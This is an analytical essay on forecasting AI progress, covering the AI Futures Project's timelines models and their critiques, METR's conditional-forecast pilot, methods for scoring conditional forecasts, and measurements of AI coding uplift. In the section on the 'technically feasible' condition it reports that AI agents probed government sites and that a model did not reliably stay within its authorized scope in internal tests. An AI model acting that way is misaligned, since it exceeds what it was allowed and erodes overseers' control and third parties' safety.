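The existing data were not enough to choose between curves. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. The two were hard to tell apart on those points, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months. titotal's six example curves, each with some argument in its favour, put the arrival of a superhuman coder anywhere from 2026 to 2035, or never.

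Some objections were about presentation. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement. The group had also promoted a graph of its forecast that did not come from the model. Each doubling was 15% easier than the last according to the caption, but 10% easier in the model.

Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that the graph did not represent a typical run of the model. They withdrew one argument for faster-than-exponential growth, accepted that the RE-Bench step might be unnecessary, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They first replied that the critique would not significantly move their median, but later amended that reply. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) reports that fixing the problems raised by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's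 median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029.

The group also found a coding error that had nothing to do with the shape of the horizon curve. Suppose that the multiplier is 1.1 today and will be 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland and Jurkovic had meant to interpolate the excess over 1, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point:

1 + 0.1 × √(7.5/0.1) ≈ 1.87

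The code interpolated the multiplier itself, which gives

1.1 × √(8.5/1.1) ≈ 3.06

This exaggerated how much early AI systems would speed up research and made the median forecast for the arrival of the superhuman coder about nine months too early.

Neither side changed its mind about whether such a model should be published at all. titotal argued that a model needs either strong theoretical support or a good match with past data, and that adding parameters without either makes it worse. The group replied that intuition plus a model is better than intuition alone, and compared its modeling to war games about Taiwan, which are useful although nobody can predict a war in detail. It also pointed out that the revised models still gave a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

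titotal was right that the model could not support a precise date, and the size of the corrections confirmed it. But the critique does not show that early dates are implausible. Most of titotal's own example curves reached the superhuman coder within ten years, so the natural response is to widen the forecast.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a method that avoids the question of which time horizon counts as automated coding. It extrapolates coding uplift. In its simplest form, the uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate until it reaches the level that corresponds to the Automated Coder:

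months = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a final uplift of 20. The uplift's excess over 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, which runs from August 2026 to May 2028.

He chose the present value by combining staff surveys, which suggested an uplift of about 4, with experiments that found much less. The table shows what happens if only that input changes.

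| Present coding uplift | Growth needed in the excess | Doublings | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 95-fold | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 19-fold | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 6.3-fold | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |

Disagreement about how much AI helps programmers today therefore shifts the forecast arrival by about 20 months. The doubling time matters about as much. With a present uplift of 2, changing it from 3.5 to 7 months moves the arrival from 15 months away to 30. The endpoint matters much less. The group's full model implies an uplift of 32 at the Automated Coder, but Kokotajlo used 20 because that model ignores ways of using AI that get coding done inefficiently. Using 32 would add only three and a half months. This low sensitivity to the endpoint is the method's main advantage over time horizons, where reasonable people disagree about the endpoint by a factor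 of 80.

titotal's test of running a model backwards is easy to apply here. With Kokotajlo's inputs, coding uplift was about 1.19 in August 2025 and 1.04 in August 2024. Those values are at least possible, although they fit equally well with a burst of progress in 2026 that will not last.

The simple model forecasts coding uplift, which has to be converted into a yearly progress multiplier. At Kokotajlo's rate, coding uplift rises from 3 at the beginning of 2027 to almost 12 at the end. If coding is half of research work and the only part AI helps with, and the labour exponent is 0.55, as in Kwa's calculation, the multiplier rises from about 1.35 to 1.95 and averages about 1.6 over the year. A forecaster can therefore expect AI to take over all coding by mid-2028 and still expect a fairly small multiplier in 2027.

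### Compute, labour and feedback

The simple model assumes that whatever has been driving AI progress will keep growing at the same rate. The full *AI Futures Model* instead simulates the causes of progress. At each step, it combines human programmers and AI agents into a total amount of coding labour. That labour, the compute available for experiments, and research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results) determine how much research gets done. Research makes software more efficient, but each further improvement takes more research than the last. More efficient software and more training compute both raise effective compute, which makes AI better at coding and at research taste in the next step.

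Slower growth in any of these inputs makes the forecast date later. In December 2025 the group compared the new model with the old time-horizon model, running both once with Lifland's median inputs. With faster-than-exponential growth in the horizon, the superhuman coder arrived in January 2027 in the old model and in December 2031 in the new one. AI's help with research had a smaller effect in the new model, which accounted for about two years of the difference. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year, and so did treating experiment compute as a separate input. Changes to other inputs added the remaining year.

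Once AI has automated coding, the forecast depends mainly on research taste. If AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, each doubling of the multiplier takes less time than the one before. In the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast, each doubling took about 30% less time. With Lifland's median inputs in the new model, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling take 20% longer, and the doublings got faster in only 38% of simulations. In the other 62%, growth in compute and further coding improvements still contribute to progress, so superintelligence could arrive within a few years even without an accelerating loop.

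The August 2026 version also includes the time needed to train a new model before a software improvement can take effect. Earlier versions let AI benefit from its own discoveries immediately, which made the fastest takeoffs too fast.

### Three ways to place the Automated Coder

The full model still needs a value for how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires. The group sets this in one of three ways, which it calls anchors. With the time-horizon anchor, the forecaster chooses a required horizon and the model calculates how much effective compute would produce it. With the uplift anchor, the forecaster supplies the present uplift and its doubling time. The model uses these to calculate how coding automation spreads from easier tasks to harder ones, and the point at which AI can do all of them. The uplift grows almost exponentially at first, and faster than that as full automation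 approaches.

The revenue anchor uses the leading AI developer's annualized revenue, which is its current revenue scaled up to a full year. The group fits revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, and finds that revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points. The forecaster then guesses how much revenue the leading company will have when it reaches the Automated Coder. Suppose that the answer is 20 times today's revenue. This takes

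15 × log₁₀ 20 ≈ 19.5 ECI points

At the group's current rate of 15 points a year, that is about 16 months. The model links revenue to capability and not directly to dates, so a shortage of data centres would push the date back and faster research would bring it forward.

Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on more than capability. A company can earn more by using a larger share of its chips to serve customers or by raising its profit margin. Nobody knows what level of revenue corresponds to automated coding, either. The group expected tenfold yearly growth to slow soon, and used a median of five to seven times a year. In the example above, growth of six times a year would put the Automated Coder 20 months away.

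Each author weights the three anchors, and the model mixes the resulting distributions. The authors gave uplift the most weight because its endpoint is clearest. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, and they measure coding ability more directly than revenue does.

### When three methods agree

The agreement between Kokotajlo's three dates is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because an anchor only sets how capable the Automated Coder has to be. All three dates rest on the same assumptions about compute growth, workforce size and returns to research, so an error in any of these would move every date in the same direction.

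The inputs can also be wrong for the same reason, even when no equation links them. Kokotajlo's estimates for uplift, revenue and time horizons all reflect how fast AI improved in 2025 and 2026. If AI companies gained a temporary boost by scaling up a new kind of training, all three trends will slow together. He considered this explanation in December 2025, when he expected the time-horizon trend to fall back towards its longer-run rate.

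The dates are also closer together than the uncertainty in the inputs would suggest. Changing the present uplift from 1.2 to 4 moves the date by 20 months, and the other anchors have endpoints that are even harder to estimate. Three methods with independent errors of that size would rarely give almost the same date. Their agreement shows that Kokotajlo's beliefs about AI are consistent with each other, but it adds little evidence that those beliefs are correct. A stronger test would have different people choose the inputs for each method without seeing one another's answers. Lifland's forecast doesn't meet that standard, because he looked at the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs.

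With inputs from Brendan, the group's newest co-author, the model gave a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for factors nobody had thought to include.

### Checking older models against later data

Enough time has passed to compare the inputs of two older models with what happened. In her 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train AGI. She took a weighted average of five guesses, such as that AGI would need about as much computing capacity as a human brain. She then forecast when effective compute would reach that level, which put AGI in the 2050s. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, and the median forecast moved from 2053 to 2043.

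Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews both models, using a report card on Davidson's model that John Crox compiled from Epoch AI's data for 2020–2025. Cotra and Davidson came close on how quickly companies would increase their spending on compute and how quickly its price would fall, but they left out growth in the length of training runs. Their largest error was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Crox's figure was 200%, which means that efficiency tripled each year.

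Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who found that by 2019 an image classifier needed about 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. The improvement was about 1.7 times a year. Cotra used a lower rate because she thought researchers could improve a narrow task with a clear benchmark more easily than something as broad as AGI. Later research found that the speed of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between tasks, and that it is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, so Cotra should have raised the rate. She wrote at the time that she had spent less time on this than on any of the model's other three main components.

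The assumed rate of algorithmic progress can change a forecast by years. Physical training compute grew about 3.6-fold a year, so if algorithms become 1.3 times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 4.7-fold a year. If they become three times as efficient each year, it grows 10.7-fold (the product before rounding). If AGI needs a million times more effective compute than today's models, getting there takes about nine years at the slower rate and less than six at the faster one. If it needs a trillion times more, it takes about 18 and 12 years. The same error in the growth rate therefore shifts a distant forecast by more years than a near one.

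Forecasters who put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model got medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, instead of 2043. The data did not test his main addition to Cotra's model, the speed-up from AI's own research, because any such speed-up was still too small by 2025 to explain why the original dates were so late. Nor did the data test how much compute AGI requires, which nobody can check until someone builds it. Alexander's impression was that Cotra's five guesses about this fitted well with how far AI had come since 2020 and how far it still seemed to have to go.

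## Conditional questions put to experts and superforecasters

A model of AI progress needs an estimate of how much AI will speed up research once it reaches a given level of skill. Instead of building a model, one can ask people for a conditional forecast of how likely a large acceleration is if AI reaches that level by a certain date. In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey of this kind, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and AI systems predict events.

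Eight AI experts and ten superforecasters, people with a proven record of high accuracy, took part. The superforecasters had either finished in the top 2% in at least one year of the 2011–2015 geopolitical tournament or done very well on a public forecasting site. The experts had either done technical research in AI or had experience forecasting its progress. One had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a related area, and three others had done research in machine learning.

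### Defining a threefold acceleration

Participants gave the probability that the rate of AI progress would more than triple if, by 2027, AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks. METR defined this increase in terms of effective compute, which would have to grow in some two-year period before 2029 by at least the same factor as in the six years from the beginning of 2018 to the beginning of 2024. If it grew tenfold a year in those six years, for example, it would have to grow a millionfold in two years, or a thousandfold each year.

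The measure of growth between an older and a newer model is how much more compute the older algorithms would need to match the newer model, given about three months to adapt them. It is hard to tell when two very different models match. Researchers used to compare how well models predict text, but this misses gains from later stages of training, such as those that teach a model to reason. The pilot instead imagined a panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. Resolving the question properly would require convening such a panel.

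If software accounts for half of progress and compute grows at its usual rate, a threefold overall acceleration requires a progress multiplier of 5, averaged over two years. If software accounts for two thirds, the required multiplier is 4. The takeoff forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland starts from a multiplier of 5.

### What the two groups answered

| Condition | Experts' median chance of threefold acceleration | Superforecasters' median |
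|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Experts and superforecasters both thought that a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely, and that improvements made after a model's main training run were the most likely to speed up.

The condition more than doubled the superforecasters' median and hardly changed the experts'. The gap between the two medians fell from 12 percentage points to 2.5, so METR concluded that seeing how AI does on month-long projects would settle most of the groups' disagreement about acceleration.

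The two figures from each group also limit how likely the condition itself could seem. With A for the event and B for the condition, any consistent forecaster's answers satisfy

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

A superforecaster who answered 8% overall and 18% if the condition held can't have given the condition more than a 44% chance (8/18). An expert who answered 20% and 20.5% could have given it up to a 98% chance, or could have thought it was unlikely and barely changed the forecast. But this limit applies to one person's answers, and the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

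The same formula explains why an easier condition made little difference. The pilot also asked participants to suppose that AI scored 1.4 on RE-Bench, roughly the average of the best human scores on its day-long tasks. Many already expected this by 2027. If a condition is 90% likely, learning that it came true can raise a 20% forecast to 22% at most. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had similar expectations in August 2025, when the median date among 13 of them for a score of 1.5 was 31 March 2027 (*When will a score of 1.5 be first reached in RE-Bench*, 2025).

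Participants gave other reasons for discounting RE-Bench. One expected developers to train towards the test, perhaps unintentionally, which would raise scores without broadly improving skill. Another thought that accelerating research takes novelty and open-ended planning, which the benchmark hardly measures. Question writers therefore face a trade-off, because a condition likely to resolve soon would often change few minds.

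The strongest condition was that a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Under that condition, the pilot's experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of global energy consumption within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar factors when asked to suppose a threefold or tenfold acceleration, so the ratio between the groups' estimates stayed about the same.

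The written reasons suggest that the groups were partly answering different questions. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, and expected AGI to change energy use drastically. Superforecasters were split on whether the acceleration implied AGI, and expected physical and technical barriers, along with human intervention, to prevent the extreme outcomes.

### What eighteen people can show

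The median of eight ranked answers is the midpoint between the fourth and the fifth. If the experts had been a random sample of a larger group, the range from their second-lowest answer to their second-highest would contain that group's median about 93% of the time. Participants differed by orders of magnitude on several of the pilot's questions, so this range would be very wide. METR calls some of its summary figures fragile for this reason, and says its experts were not representative of the field.

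The difference between 20.5% and 18% is therefore far too small to show that one group was more pessimistic than the other. The superforecasters' rise from 8% to 18% is somewhat better evidence, because the same ten people answered both questions. The most useful result is that month-long projects seem to be a better test of people's views about acceleration than RE-Bench. The pilot collected answers only once, unlike the long-running panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

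### Scoring a forecast that has a condition

A conditional forecast usually can't be scored if its condition fails. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) let such questions resolve to "None". Prediction markets refund the bets.

Suppose a forecaster publishes 20 conditional forecasts, and each condition has a 10% chance of coming true. On average, two will resolve. If the conditions are independent, there is a 12% chance that none resolves and a 68% chance that no more than two do. The forecaster would have to publish 200 to expect 20 outcomes. Conditions about AI are also likely to come true together, since many require fast progress. In the extreme case, where either all the conditions come true or none do, there is a 90% chance that nothing resolves and a 10% chance that all 20 forecasts resolve in the same unusual world, where their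 outcomes will also be correlated.

The grader gets more out of the 20 forecasts by scoring the conditions as well. The log score makes this easy, because

log P(A and B) = log P(B) + log P(A given B)

If the condition B comes true, the forecaster gets a score for having predicted it plus a score for the event. If B does not come true, the score is log P(not B). The table compares two invented forecasters, C and D, each of whom repeats one set of answers for all 20 questions. The condition comes true in two of the questions, and the event follows both times.

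| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of each condition | 10% | 30% |
| Stated chance of the event, given the condition | 60% | 90% |
| Score for the 20 conditions | −6.50 | −8.83 |
| Score for the two resolved events | −1.02 | −0.21 |
| Total | −7.52 | −9.04 |

C wins by about 1.5 because C better estimated how often the conditions would come true. D did better on the events, but only two of them affected the score. Scoring the conditions therefore solves only part of the problem. It tests how well each forecaster judges which conditions are likely, but in 18 of the 20 cases the stated chance of the event had no effect on the score. A grader should report the two parts separately, or readers may think C's lead shows skill at judging what happens after a milestone.

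When conditional forecasts are scored only if their conditions come true, forecasters still get the best expected score by answering honestly. But they can choose which of their claims are likely to be tested. A confident claim attached to a condition with a 1% chance will be scored only about once in a hundred times.

Organisers can avoid some of the waiting by choosing a condition that is about to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomized trial that the organisation Active Site was running in August 2025 to test whether language models help novices do laboratory work. Active Site wanted forecasters to predict the result and to record beforehand how it would change their estimates of biological risk. After the forecasters had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts, their risk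 estimates fell into a notably narrower range, though some of them may simply have moved towards the rest of the group. Recording the planned changes lets a grader check whether people update as they said they would, even when the risk itself may not resolve for decades.

### Observing a condition and bringing it about

The same question can have different answers depending on whether it begins "if we observe a cap on training compute" or "if a government imposes a cap on training compute." *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses P(Y | X) for the first kind of probability and P(Y | do(X)) for the second. The *do* means that someone sets X from outside, regardless of what would otherwise have caused it.

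Suppose a government is more likely to cap compute when AI is advancing quickly, because fast progress alarms people.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that progress is of this kind | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a cap | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of the Automated Coder by 2029, with a cap | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of the Automated Coder by 2029, without a cap | 70% | 10% |

The cap delays AI in both columns. But someone who learns only that there is a cap should raise the chance of fast progress to 80%, which puts the chance of the Automated Coder at 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5% = 41%. With no cap, the same calculation gives 34%. Someone who mistook the difference between these two figures for the effect of the policy would conclude that capping compute speeds AI up.

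To find the effect of the policy, the forecaster keeps the original chances of fast and slow progress. The formula is called the back-door adjustment:

P(A | do(B)) = Σ P(*z*) × P(A | B, *z*)

Here *z* stands for fast or slow progress. As Potash (2026) explains in *Latent Coherence*, the formula works if *z* is the only thing that influences both the policy and the outcome, and the policy doesn't affect *z*. The formula gives a 27.5% chance with the cap and 40% without it. So the cap lowers the chance by 12.5 percentage points, even though observing the cap raises it by seven.

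The METR pilot used the first kind of question because a high score on month-long projects was meant to indicate research ability. If a company achieved that score by training its AI on very similar projects, the score would be a weaker sign of that ability, and the pilot's 18% and 20.5% figures would no longer apply.

Forecasters can answer the second kind of question with a simulation, by reducing the compute input and running it again. The AI Futures Project added training runs to its model partly for this purpose. The answer depends on the model's assumptions, and events can't confirm it directly, because nobody can observe the same years both with and without the policy.

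### "As fast as is technically feasible"

When the AI Futures Project adopted this condition in August 2026, it said that such a forecast is more informative than one that guesses how likely slowdowns of various sizes are. There is a good case for this, because a government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what would happen without intervention. A forecast that already assumes some intervention would mix a prediction about AI with a prediction about politics.

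The phrase soon proved vague. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

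In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, this time with no end date. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company would resume only when confident that it had more safeguards in place. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

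Whether the condition still held depends on how one words it.

| Wording | After the pauses of 2026 |
|---|---|
| No government slowdown | Still held, since the companies had paused on their own |
| No government or self-imposed slowdown | Failed, at least for the companies that paused |
| As fast as is technically feasible, taken literally | Failed, and had probably never held |

Lifland and Jurkovic used the second wording for their timelines forecast in April 2025, and it is much clearer than the later phrase. Read literally, the later phrase is too strict to be useful, because companies always do some things that slow research, such as using chips to serve customers or testing a model before they train the next one. The group presumably meant something looser, and gave government intervention as its example of a slowdown.

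A grader who accepts that the condition failed must still decide how much a missed date should count. A two-week pause can't excuse missing a date by a year. The grader could extend the deadline by the length of each pause, but that may be too lenient, because a company can continue other research during a pause and a rival that didn't pause may reach the milestone first. The shelved release is an even weaker excuse for a late Automated Coder, because a company could develop and use one without releasing it.

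Critics object that conditional forecasts can hide a forecaster's mistakes, especially if the forecaster decides afterwards whether the condition held. If an AI capability arrives early, the forecaster counts a success, but if it arrives late, they can say that a slowdown broke the condition. Suppose someone makes 100 claims at 50% probability, and only 30 come true. If half of the 70 failures are excused, the record becomes 30 successes out of 65, or 46%, and an overconfident forecaster looks well calibrated.

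A careful grader can also be unfair to the forecaster. In the compute cap example, a forecaster who correctly calculates what would happen if nobody imposed a cap says 40%. But a grader who counts only the cases that happened to have no cap will see the Automated Coder arrive in 34% of them, because fast progress provokes caps and the cases without one are disproportionately slow. Similarly, if companies pause when their AI becomes alarming, progress in the years without pauses will tend to be slower than a sound forecast of what is technically feasible would predict.

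Conditional forecasts can be used in the way the objection describes, but that isn't a reason to give them up. The forecaster can say beforehand which events count as a slowdown and how long they must last, name someone else to judge this, and give a probability that the condition will hold. For instance, someone who gives a 60% chance of no slowdown by mid-2028, and a 50% chance of the Automated Coder by then if there is none, has given a 30% chance to both, which a grader can score whatever happens. Publishing an unconditional forecast would also help, because readers can't work it out from these two numbers without knowing what the forecaster expects under a slowdown.

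### AI systems as conditional forecasters

Panels of experts are slow and expensive, but an AI system can answer thousands of conditional questions in a day. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that this might also help with causal questions. A forecaster who wants to separate a policy's effect from those of ten other yes-or-no factors has 1,024 combinations of factors to consider, which an AI could work through but a person could not. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works.

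It isn't yet clear that AI systems are good at conditional questions. About a year before the interview, the institute had found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was. The researchers expected gradual improvement but still rated AI below top superforecasters, and they wouldn't guess how it compared with an average intelligent person.

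Researchers also disagree about how good AI is at ordinary forecasting. In July 2026 the institute claimed that AI had reached parity with superforecasters. *The Copier Line* objects that on questions taken from prediction markets, none of the AI forecasters with enough resolved questions to test had beaten the market price it was given. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters remained ahead of individual bots on Metaculus' leaderboard.

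Lee and colleagues devised a way to score causal questions using the strategy game Freeciv. An AI reads a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and predicts what will happen later. The researchers then copy the saved game, change one thing, such as a civilization's form of government, and let it continue. Their pilot compared each model's forecast for the altered game with the forecast it had made before hearing of the change. For each of the nine models, being told of the change brought its forecasts closer to the outcome on average.

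The forecasts could still be poor. When Lee and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 about a change of government, its Brier score on the altered game was 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Its score was 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing and 0.169 with no condition, so the wording alone didn't confuse the model. They describe these tests as demonstrations, and a game with fixed rules and simple computer opponents is much easier to simulate than the AI industry.

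Other researchers check whether an AI's conditional answers are consistent with one another, which doesn't require waiting for outcomes. Potash asked seven models for the probability of an event, the probabilities of its possible causes, and the probability of the event given each cause, all in separate conversations. The prompts included the evidence, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine. For the two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer was on average within two percentage points of the one implied by the other answers. Three others had inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Almost all models passed a simple test of the back-door adjustment, but its questions included a complete table of counts, which no forecaster of AI progress has.

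Language models' forecasts become less consistent when questions are more complicated. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about future stock returns and calculated how much a gambler could be sure of winning by betting against their answers. A perfectly consistent forecaster would allow no guaranteed profit, but these models allowed between 0.2% and 20% of the amount staked. In further tests on the most consistent model, the guaranteed profit rose when questions linked two stocks or several days, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. Questions about AI progress usually link several events and include a lot of irrelevant detail.

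Inconsistent answers are a useful warning sign of inaccurate forecasts. In Potash's tests, every model tended to be less accurate where its answers were less consistent. Paleka and colleagues found that AI systems that broke the rule P(B) × P(A given B) = P(A and B) more badly tended to have worse Brier scores, with a correlation above 0.9, though they tested models from 2024. But making a system's answers more consistent did not make its forecasts more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone who is certain of one absurd outcome can be perfectly consistent.

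Conditional questions about AI itself may be especially hard for these systems. Astral Codex Ten asked the institute's researchers what an AI forecaster does when told to assume that people who expect very fast progress are right. They said it raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what else would follow.

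## Measuring the rate that came about

Nobody can observe the progress multiplier directly, so graders estimate it from things they can measure: how long programmers take with and without AI, how much researchers think AI helps them, how much work a company hands over to it, and how fast new models improve. In 2025 and 2026, estimates from these methods ranged from a slowdown to a fourfold speed-up.

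### Trials that take AI away

A randomized trial comes closest to the comparison in the definition. In METR's early 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers submitted 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. On average, tasks took 19% longer with AI. Economists had predicted they would take 39% less time and machine-learning experts 38% less, according to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

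METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed relative to working without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Ten of the same developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
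| New developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both later intervals include zero. METR thinks the later estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more people drop out.

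If developers hold back a few tasks from a trial, the results can miss most of AI's effect on their speed. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts the time for seven of them by 4% and reduces the other three to one hour each. All ten then take 70.2 hours instead of 100, so the developer works 1.42 times as fast. If the developer submits only the first seven, the measured speed-up is 1.04.

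Other problems are harder to correct. Developers who ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, couldn't say how long a task had taken. Some developers left tasks unfinished when random assignment barred them from using AI, and one finished none of those tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) examines the variation behind the trial's overall speed-up of about 6%, and estimates speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers.

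Even a flawless trial of this kind would measure coding uplift, which only partly determines the progress multiplier. If coding is half of research and labour has an exponent of 0.55, as in Kwa's calculation, a coding uplift of 1.2 gives a multiplier of only 1.05. The developers also weren't doing AI research, and they used 2025 tools. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and trials with fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI for all their tasks, which would stop developers from picking tasks but give them even more reason not to take part.

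### Asking the people who use it

Surveys cost far less than trials, and companies can give them to the researchers whose speed matters. The answers to Anthropic's April 2026 survey had a geometric mean of 4x. A geometric mean averages the logarithms of the answers, so a few very large ones count for less than they would in an ordinary average. An earlier survey, for the model Claude Opus 4.6, had only 16 respondents, whose answers ranged from 1.3x to 8x.

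One difficulty with surveys is that respondents may interpret the same question differently. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked about speed and value separately. When asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, the workers gave a median answer of 3x. The medians were between 1.4x and 2x for questions about value, such as how long they would have needed without AI to produce equally valuable work.

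The gap arises because people take on different tasks once AI makes them cheap. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long to build by hand. Measured by speed, the academic's uplift is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

although the website may add very little to the research. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys also have in mind the tasks they now do with AI, which would make their answers too high. A multiplier depends on value, so the value questions are the better guide, though respondents find them harder. Two of METR's value questions should have produced matching answers and didn't.

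METR also has direct evidence that people overestimate their own gains. In its early trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points. METR knows of no other study that combines a survey and an experiment on the same people. METR also examined the seven survey respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the early trial, gave lower answers than any other group.

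The survey answers can be roughly corrected for exaggeration. Respondents put their uplift in March 2025 at 1.3x, while the trial measured 0.84x at about that time, a ratio of about 1.55. If people always exaggerate by that factor, the 2x that METR's respondents reported for March 2026 was really about 1.3x, and Anthropic's 4x was about 2.6x. But the trial and the surveys covered different people, and nobody knows whether the exaggeration has stayed constant as the tools improved. METR's respondents may also be unusually interested in AI, since only about 2% of the people it emailed took part.

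Researchers can avoid relying on memory by examining records of the work. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 sessions in which seven METR staff members used the coding tool Claude Code. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the author compared this with the time the staff had spent. The time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x across the seven people. The author regards these figures as a soft upper limit on the true uplift, since they include tasks that nobody would have done without AI.

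### What company records measure

Anthropic's report of an eightfold rise in merged code per person does not depend on anyone's memory, but it has the same problem of not measuring the value of the work. The State of AI notes that the company called the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Kwa argues that the eightfold figure is still informative. If more code is a poor substitute for the rest of research, people will spend less time coding as it gets faster, so AI must have made coding about 23 times faster for them to produce eight times as much. If it is a good substitute, they will spend most of their time coding, and a speed-up of about five is enough. The research uplift is between 2.75 and 2.91 in both cases, because the eightfold figure already reflects how people chose to spend their time.

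In METR's early trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, which suggests roughly how much AI pads out code. If the true figure is 1.83 and AI mostly speeds up unimportant code, Kwa gets a research uplift of about 2. He doubts that padding explains much more than that, because in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code, and output has more than tripled since. His central estimate of the uplift is 2.5, which gives a multiplier of about 1.7. His colleague Nate Rush thinks the real increase in useful code may be nearer 2.5x than 8x, in which case the same method gives an uplift of 1.6 and a multiplier of 1.3.

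In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research AI does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that 26% of the work was at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at least at AL3. No area had reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to do the rating.

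The share of work that AI leads is hard to convert into a speed. If researchers used to spend 26% of their time on that work and now spend none, they finish everything in 74% of the time, an uplift of 1.35. The true uplift would be higher if AI also speeds up the work it doesn't lead, and lower if supervision takes a lot of time. If a company instead keeps doing its old work in the old way and adds new AI-led work equal to 35% of it, AI's share also reaches 26% (35/135), but the old work gets done no faster.

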